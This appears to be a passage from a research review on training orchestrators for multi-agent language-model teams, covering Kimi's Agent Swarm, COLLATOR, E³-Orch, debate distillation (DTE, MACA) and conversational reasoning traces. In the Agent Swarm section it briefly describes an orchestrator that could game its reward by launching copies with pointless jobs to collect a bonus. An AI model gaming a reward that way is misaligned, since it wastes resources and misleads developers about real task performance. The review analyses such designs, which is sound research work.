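Only the orchestrator changes during training. The copies stay frozen at an earlier stage of training, and the orchestrator treats their reports like results from any other tool. The developers chose this design because training every copy on the final result could reward poor work when the answer is right and punish good work when it is wrong. Freezing the copies also gives the orchestrator a stable team to learn with. To save computation, the developers started with smaller models as helpers and moved to larger ones later.

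The reward has three terms:

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_performance.

The last term measures how well the team did the task. By itself it can lead to "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator settles into doing everything alone, without testing whether a team would do better. The first term therefore gives a bonus for starting copies. But an orchestrator could earn that bonus by starting dozens of copies with pointless jobs, which the developers call spurious parallelism. The middle term discourages this by rewarding subtasks that the copies complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on task performance.

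The training tasks also encourage teamwork. The developers wrote tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its step limit, such as searching many independent sources or downloading large numbers of files. The prompts never tell the orchestrator to use copies, but doing so helps it finish these tasks. The training shows that a model can learn to use a team when a team helps, but it gives less evidence that the model learns to work alone when a team doesn't help.

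The developers limit "critical steps" instead of total steps. For each stage, they add the orchestrator's steps to those of the copy that takes the most steps, then sum the stages. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three copies and another to combine their results, and the copies take 10, 14 and 20 steps. The task takes 2 + 20 = 22 critical steps but 2 + 10 + 14 + 20 = 46 steps in all. If steps take equally long, the team finishes in less than half the time one agent would need for 46 steps, but all 46 steps still cost money.

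If the copies split the same work more evenly, into 14, 15 and 15 steps, the critical steps would fall to 17 and the total would stay at 46. If a fourth copy took 20 steps and found nothing, the critical steps would stay at 22 and the total would rise to 66. The measure therefore rewards good division of labour, but it doesn't penalize wasted steps by copies that take no more steps than the slowest one.

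In the developers' own tests, Agent Swarm raised the score on BrowseComp, the web-search test Anthropic used, from 60.6% to 78.4%. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts, it raised the score from 72.7% to 79.0% and reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. On a private benchmark that the developers designed to suit parallel work, it raised the score from 41.6% to 58.3%.

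A single K2.5 agent achieved much of the BrowseComp gain without a team by discarding old material when its context filled up. It scored 74.9%, 3.5 points below the swarm. The swarm may help partly because each copy starts with an empty context and returns only its findings. The developers compare scores, critical steps and running times but don't hold total tokens equal, so these results are better evidence of speed than of efficiency.

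According to Zhang, Moonshot reports that Kimi K2.6 can run up to 300 agents and 4,000 coordinated steps, compared with 100 agents and 1,500 steps for its predecessor, K2.5. These figures don't show that 300 agents do better than 100, and Zhang treats them as the company's claims rather than as reproduced results.

### Which decision earned the reward?

A reward based only on the final answer doesn't separate a coordinator's good choices from its bad ones. For example, a coordinator might pick the right workers and write clear instructions, but fail to show the last worker an important result. If the answer is wrong, GRPO makes every part of the plan less likely, including the good parts. Training should still favor the good choices eventually, but only after many attempts.

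COLLATOR, the system built by Chen and colleagues, tests individual decisions by changing them. Its coordinator writes a structured plan that gives each agent a duty, a model size (7, 14 or 32 billion parameters) and a list of the agents whose output it may read. After running the plan, the training program makes one of three edits. It removes one agent's access to another's output, replaces a specific duty with a generic one, or moves one agent down to the next smaller model. It then runs the edited plan and calculates

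ΔR = reward of the original plan − reward of the edited plan.

The reward is higher for a right answer and for using few tokens, and lower for complicated teams. Suppose a plan that uses the large model to check a sum gets a reward of 1.9. If the medium model checks it instead, the answer is still right and the plan costs less to run, so the reward is 2.1. The difference, ΔR, is 1.9 − 2.1 = −0.2, so training makes "medium" more likely than "large" at that point in the plan. The comparison applies only to that choice. The program ignores very small differences and caps the influence of very large ones. Training also uses ordinary GRPO along with these comparisons.

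Changing one decision isolates its effect on reward only if the rest of the run stays the same. If workers answer differently from one run to the next, some of the difference in reward may be due to chance. This method can also undervalue backups. If two agents make the same correct check, removing access to either one doesn't change the result, so both links look useless even though the team needs one of them.

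Chen and colleagues compared training with and without the edits, starting from the same partly trained coordinator.

| Benchmark | GRPO only (%) | GRPO and edits (%) | Change in worker tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 83.1 | 84.3 | −15.5% |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 93.4 | 94.3 | −10.2% |
| Algebra questions (AQuA) | 85.4 | 86.2 | −31.7% |

The gains in accuracy are small (two questions out of 254 on AQuA), and the savings in tokens are more useful. The method is also sensitive to its settings. When Chen and colleagues doubled the weight given to the edits, accuracy on MMLU fell to 78.4%, well below the result with no edits.

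Across six benchmarks, COLLATOR averaged 90.7%, compared with 88.5% for the best hand-designed team and 86.8% for a vote over one model's answers. Much of its lead over voting comes from MMLU, where the vote scored 67.5%, worse than the 74.5% of a single answer with no reasoning prompt. That suggests a problem with the prompt or with how the program read the answers. On the other five benchmarks, COLLATOR's lead over the vote averaged 1.4 points.

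*E³-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to individual decisions by rerunning the work from a chosen point. Its coordinator sets one intermediate goal at a time, divides it into subtasks, and uses the results to choose the next goal. During training, a program returns to one of these decisions, keeps everything that came before it, and has the coordinator decide again and continue to the end. Several such branches show how often each choice leads to a right answer and what it costs. The coordinator can adapt its later decisions to the new choice, whereas COLLATOR keeps the rest of the plan fixed when it changes a decision.

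With only a few branches, a success may be luck. E³-Orch therefore sets the reward for a choice to the probability that its true success rate is higher than that of a choice that failed every time in the same number of attempts. One success in one attempt earns 0.83, and four in four earn 0.996. Two successes in four attempts earn 0.92, more than one success in one, because they are stronger evidence that the choice can work. Separate rewards favour cheaper choices and plans that the program can run.

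Replacing the branches with ordinary separate attempts lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points in mathematics, 4.2 points in simulated household and shopping tasks, and 4.2 points in research. It also increased token use. This is better evidence for solving the credit problem than COLLATOR's ablation, at least when a task takes many steps.

### Coordinating unfamiliar workers

A coordinator that has learned how particular models behave may be of little use when those models change. The Conductor's developers partly addressed this by training it further with a random selection of workers available for each question. Using only the open models, it then beat Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10% when the workers' reasoning was restricted. Those open models all came from the original set of seven, so the test shows that the Conductor can cope when some workers are missing, but not that it can use new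 ones.

Liu and colleagues gave E³-Orch a harder test by training it with Qwen2.5-7B as the worker model and then switching to GPT-5 mini. They trained rival coordinators under the same settings. The table shows results for ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, and GAIA, a set of questions that require research and tools.

| Method | ALFWorld, Qwen (%) | ALFWorld, GPT-5 mini (%) | GAIA, Qwen (%) | GAIA, GPT-5 mini (%) |
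|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer debate, no training | 55.3 | 90.2 | 9.1 | 32.5 |
| MASRouter | 63.1 | 88.9 | 15.1 | 31.2 |
| MAS-Orchestra | 68.8 | 92.0 | 17.2 | 43.1 |
| E³-Orch | 70.2 | 95.1 | 20.5 | 45.7 |

E³-Orch scored highest on all seven benchmarks in the study with either worker model. MASRouter clearly beat debate with the Qwen workers but fell slightly behind it on five of the seven benchmarks with GPT-5 mini. A learned coordinator can therefore lose its advantage over an untrained debate when the workers change. Adding a third worker improved E³-Orch's results but lowered MASRouter's by about eight or nine points.

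One likely reason for the difference is that E³-Orch is given a short profile of each worker's abilities, cost and tools. It can learn a general rule, such as giving hard subtasks to the more capable worker, and apply it to a worker it has never called. The Conductor is given only a number for each worker, so what it learned about Model 2's strengths would mislead it if another model took that number.

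The E³-Orch study does not include a vote. Its main efficiency measure, on which E³-Orch leads the best rival by 16% to 59%, counts only the tokens that the workers write. It leaves out the coordinator's plans and everything the workers read, which can make up most of a team's cost.

### What training costs

Each training attempt requires the workers to do a whole task. The worker calls for the Conductor's 51,200 training plans cost about $1,200 in total, assuming the average plan cost the same as in the controlled tests. The training itself ran on two high-end graphics processors. That is cheap for a company with many questions to answer, though these figures leave out failed experiments and staff time. Longer tasks cost far more, because one attempt may involve dozens of agents and hundreds of searches.

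The editing method in COLLATOR increased training tokens by 21.6%, from 7.33 million to 8.90 million. By the end of training, it saved about 150 worker tokens per question. At that rate, the savings would offset the extra 1.57 million training tokens after roughly 10,000 questions, if all tokens cost the same.

A coordinator has to recoup its training cost before its worker models become outdated. The Conductor learned to use GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which all date from 2025 and have stronger successors. Retraining it for each new generation could still be affordable at this scale, but for a developer who changes models often, a strong untrained coordinator or one that reads worker profiles may be more practical.

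### Inspecting a learned plan

A plan from the Conductor or COLLATOR is easy to read. It lists each worker's instructions and the earlier results that worker can see, and a person or program can check it before anything runs. COLLATOR's checker rejects plans that refer to missing agents or give an agent access to work that doesn't exist yet, and more than 99% of the trained coordinator's plans pass.

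A learned coordinator's plan is easier to read than to predict. Developers can test a fixed team's structure thoroughly, but a learned coordinator may write a different structure for every question, so tests can cover only a sample. The plan also doesn't show why the coordinator chose Model 2. The reasons lie in the coordinator's weights, and any reasoning it writes may not reflect them. The problem is worse for Kimi's swarm, which can start new copies in response to what earlier ones find, so no complete plan exists in advance. The record of a finished task may run to more than a thousand steps.

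### Who has checked the results?

Most of the evidence comes from people testing their own systems. Sakana AI sells a product based on the Conductor, and Moonshot reports the results for its own model, partly on a private benchmark. Chen and colleagues did not compare COLLATOR with the Conductor, and Liu and colleagues did not test the Conductor, TRINITY, or Kimi's swarm.

In the E³-Orch study, Liu and colleagues partly checked older learned coordinators by rerunning several of them with the same workers and tools. Every one they reran beat peer debate on all seven benchmarks with the Qwen workers. But the researchers had less reason to find the best settings for these coordinators than for their own method.

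MASRouter's performance depends heavily on the setting. In the E³-Orch study, it beat every single-agent method when the workers were copies of Qwen2.5-7B. In the Conductor study, where it chose among seven very different workers, it averaged 56.9%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro alone scored 64.1%.

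## Can one model learn to hold the debate inside its own reasoning?

The evidence so far suggests that one model can only partly learn to hold the debate inside its own reasoning. In one study, single models trained on the results of three-agent debates usually became more accurate than the debates. In another, debate among trained copies still beat one trained copy on every test. If a model could learn everything from peer debate, a developer would need the extra copies only during training, and users would pay for only one answer per question.

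### Turning debates into training data

Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE*, train a model on debates without giving it the right answers. Their method has four steps:

1. Several agents answer a question separately. If they all agree, the program accepts the answer and skips the debate.
2. Otherwise, they debate for up to five rounds. Each agent must say what could be wrong with its own answer, name a flaw in two other agents' reasoning, and add a new step of reasoning if it changes its answer. A majority vote settles any remaining disagreement.
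3. The program stores the question, the agreed answer and a shortened explanation. The explanation keeps steps that at least two agents gave or that introduced a new manipulation of symbols.
4. One model trains on this material using GRPO, the method that also trained the Conductor. It then replaces its earlier version among the debaters, and the cycle can repeat up to five times.

The reward for an answer is

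r = 2 × (matches the agreed answer) + 0.5 × (follows the format) + 0.5 × exp(−length/120),

where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false, and length is in tokens. A correctly formatted answer of 120 tokens earns 2.68 if it matches the group's answer and 0.68 if it doesn't, whether or not the group is right.

The table shows results after one cycle on GSM-Plus, a harder set of problems based on GSM8K.

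| Model | Alone, before (%) | Three-agent debate (%) | Alone, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 42.0 | 53.3 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61.8 | 68.0 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.6 | 74.2 | 74.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 71.8 | 77.3 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.7 | 51.1 | 53.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.6 | 60.8 | 66.2 |

The average gain was 8.9 points over the original model and 2.4 points over the debate. The smallest Qwen model gained most, but the larger Llama gained more than the smaller Llama, so size alone doesn't predict the benefit. On GSM8K, the average gain was 3.1 points, but Qwen2.5 7B lost 2.4.

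Training on mathematics rarely harmed accuracy on science and commonsense questions, which rose in 29 of 36 tests. Srivastava and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to the smallest Qwen model, but the largest loss was 3.9 points, for Llama 3.2 3B on a set of science questions. Models with at least 7 billion parameters never lost more than 0.2 points.

Repeating the cycle added little. In the second round, the larger models gained at most 0.8 points and more often became less accurate, while the smallest lost 2.8 of the 13.9 points it had gained on GSM-Plus.

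These results don't show how much the debates contributed, because the main comparison doesn't include a model trained on the results of a plain vote. Training only on the questions that went to debate gave an average score 4.4 points lower than training on all the questions, including those on which the agents agreed at once. The full set was also larger, which may explain some of the difference. But a unanimous first round is equivalent to a vote, so voting may account for a good part of the gain.

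### Learning from the majority and the dissenters

*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2025) did include that comparison. Its method, Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment (MACA), also uses the group's answer as the target, but its most successful versions learn from the dissenting responses too. Three copies of a small model debate for two rounds. A program then sorts the final responses by whether they match the majority answer, and training makes the matching responses more likely relative to the others. Unlike debaters trained to persuade a judge, no agent has a side to defend.

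One version uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises the penalty

−log σ(β[log(p₊/q₊) − log(p₋/q₋)]).

Here p₊ and p₋ are the model's probabilities for a majority response and a dissenting one, and q₊ and q₋ are the same probabilities before training. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β was usually 0.1. If training doubles the probability of the majority response and halves that of the dissenting one, the penalty falls from 0.693 to 0.626. Every token of the reasoning affects these probabilities, so the model learns from the reasoning as well as the final answer. The training prompts also include the other agents' earlier responses, which gives the model practice in using them.

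The best version of MACA raised Llama 8B's accuracy on MATH from 22.9% to 46.0% when the model worked alone, and from 32.8% to 59.7% when three copies debated. Across four models and three mathematics benchmarks, a trained model working alone beat debate among three copies of the original model in six of twelve cases, all with Llama models. Debate among trained copies beat a single trained copy in all twelve cases, by 4.6 to 23.0 points. Training therefore gave the single model only part of the benefit of having several responses.

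Over eight combinations of model and benchmark, DPO on debate results improved a single model by an average of 13.3 points, compared with 5.7 points for DPO on a vote over the first answers. But each debate used six responses and each vote only three. Comparing debate with a vote over six answers would show whether the exchange itself improved the training data.

A tight limit on output also inflated some of the gains. Samanta and colleagues capped most responses at 256 tokens, so many untrained models were cut off before answering. They attribute almost all of Llama 3B's gain on MATH to better reasoning rather than to finishing more answers. Yet doubling the limit to 512 tokens raised the untrained model's score from 32.0% to 60.8%, a larger gain than training had produced at 256 tokens. With 512 tokens, training added only 6.4 points on MATH and nothing on GSM8K. Qwen 2B still gained 15.6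 and 24.6 points, so training does more than shorten answers, at least for a weaker model.

### When the group is wrong

Both methods reward agreement, so they can reinforce an error that the agents share. In one MACA debate, the agents had to calculate the range of a car that had used 4 gallons to travel 100 miles and had a 12-gallon tank. One agent correctly answered 300 miles, but the group chose 48. Training on that debate would favour responses of 48 and discourage the correct one.

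Training on a wrong group answer may do little harm if the model rarely gives that answer, but it reinforces common mistakes. MACA's version of GRPO samples eight new answers per question, gives each a reward of 1 if it matches the group's answer and 0 otherwise, then subtracts the average reward. If the group's answer is wrong and none of the eight repeats it, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If five repeat it and two of the others are right, each matching answer gets +0.375 and each right answer gets −0.625, so training makes the right answer less likely.

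Wrong labels were common in both studies. The three-agent debates in the GSM-Plus table were wrong on 23% to 49% of problems, and the training debates may well have had similar error rates. Samanta and colleagues checked 2,226 responses to 742 problems and found that 68.0% of the majority responses and 28.1% of the dissenting ones were right. Majority agreement was still a better sign of correctness than the model's own confidence, since only 51.5% of the high-confidence responses were right.

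Average accuracy improved despite these errors. Samanta and colleagues found that training on consensus worked about as well as training on true answers. With DPO, the single-model average was 51.5% for consensus and 49.1% for true answers. But some of the training on true answers plainly went wrong, so this doesn't mean that consensus is as good as the truth. With another training method, training on true answers cut Llama 3B's accuracy on GSM8K from 57.3% to 27.3%.

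The averages also don't show how many right answers training turned wrong. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that their method could amplify a model's existing biases. The method also made agents agree more often. Among copies of Qwen 2B on GSM8K, the share of unanimous debates rose from 13.4% to 43.4%, so disagreement would give less warning of any errors the copies still shared.

### Reasoning that reads like a conversation

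Some models may learn a kind of internal debate without training on debates. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which learned through reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. They compared the models' reasoning on 8,262 problems with that of similar models without this training.

Gemini 2.5 Pro counted four behaviours in each chain of thought, namely questions with answers, shifts of perspective, conflicts between perspectives, and reconciliation of those perspectives. After the researchers adjusted for the problem and the length of the reasoning, questions with answers were 34.5 percentage points more common in DeepSeek-R1 than in DeepSeek-V3, and shifts of perspective were 21.3 points more common. QwQ-32B exceeded its counterpart by 45.9 and 37.8 points on the same two behaviours. It also showed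 more conflict, by 29.3 points, but the text reports no such difference for DeepSeek-R1.

Gemini also estimated how many "voices" each chain of thought contained and described their personalities and expertise. To check the estimates, Kim, Lai and colleagues gave Gemini 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated strongly with the true numbers (0.86). But every debate had at least two participants, so the check can't show whether Gemini would find several voices in a record of one person thinking aloud.

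To test whether the conversational style affects accuracy, the researchers changed the internal activity of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into thousands of features, each of which responds to a particular pattern in the text. They chose a feature linked to surprise or realisation, as in "Oh!", that occurred in conversation 65.7% of the time.

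The model then attempted 1,024 puzzles that involve combining a given set of numbers to reach a target. For example, the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32: (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Amplifying the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8% and increased all four conversational behaviours. Suppressing it lowered accuracy only to 23.8%, so the model's ordinary performance doesn't seem to depend much on this feature.

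Another experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B with rewards only for right answers and correct formatting. Over 250 training steps, accuracy on the puzzles rose from almost zero to about 58%, and questions and conflicting perspectives became more common even though neither was rewarded. Giving the model examples of dialogue before this training made it learn faster. After 40 steps, it scored about 38%, compared with 28% for a model that had seen the same problems solved by a single voice. A Qwen model with no such examples eventually caught up, so for Qwen the dialogue did not raise final accuracy. With Llama 3.2 3B, the gap between the dialogue and single-voice models was wider, at 40% to 18% after 150 steps.

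### A debate or a habit of checking?

In his newsletter, Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark takes the study as a sign that models must simulate other perspectives, or even other minds, to solve hard problems. Kim, Lai and colleagues are more cautious and decline to say whether the text represents a simulated group or a single mind imagining a discussion.

Self-checking written as dialogue explains most of the evidence as well as internal debate does. The definition of conflict includes phrases such as "Wait, that can't be right", which a person might write on finding a mistake in their own sum. Amplifying the surprise feature also made the model check its results about 5.8 more times per solution. Amplifying a random feature linked to conversation improved accuracy by only 4.2 points more than amplifying a random feature unrelated to it, compared with the 27.7-point gain from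 the surprise feature.

Kim, Lai and colleagues estimate that checking and similar strategies account for about a fifth of the surprise feature's effect, and treat the rest as a direct effect. But that remainder includes anything their counts missed, so it may not come from an exchange of perspectives. The examples of dialogue are better evidence that the dialogue form itself helps, although they don't show that the voices represent separate views.

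Each internal voice continues a text that contains everything written so far, so an early mistake can influence every voice after it. Separate agents write their first answers without seeing one another's, so a vote among them draws on at least some independent evidence. One chain of thought can't replace those independent attempts, even if the model has learned to question its own work.

### What is left for other agents to add

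A model that already checks itself should gain less from debate, because other agents have fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers they could wrongly overturn. The mistakes that remain may also be harder to correct.

One earlier result fits this prediction. When Tran and Kiela prompted a single Gemini 2.5 Pro agent to weigh different interpretations first, it closed most of the gap between it and multi-agent debate. However, their experiment changed only the prompt and did not train the model to reason differently.

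MACA's results are mixed. After one cycle of training, the average lead of a three-agent debate over one agent's first answer fell from 15.8 points to 8.9 on GSM8K but rose from 13.6 to 17.4 on the harder MATH problems. Both patterns held for all four models. This may be because the trained models could solve more of the easy problems alone but still benefited from help on the hard ones. But MACA also taught the models to use other agents' responses, and these figures compare six responses with one, so they don't isolate the effect of self-checking.

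None of the studies described here tests the prediction directly. A direct test would vary how much a model checks itself, keep everything else the same, and measure what outside debate adds over a vote with the same budget. Researchers are pursuing both approaches. *AgentArk* (2026) aims to distil a team's abilities into one model, and in *MAD-OPD* (2026) two teacher models debate to train a student. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to prepare reasoning models for debates with other agents.
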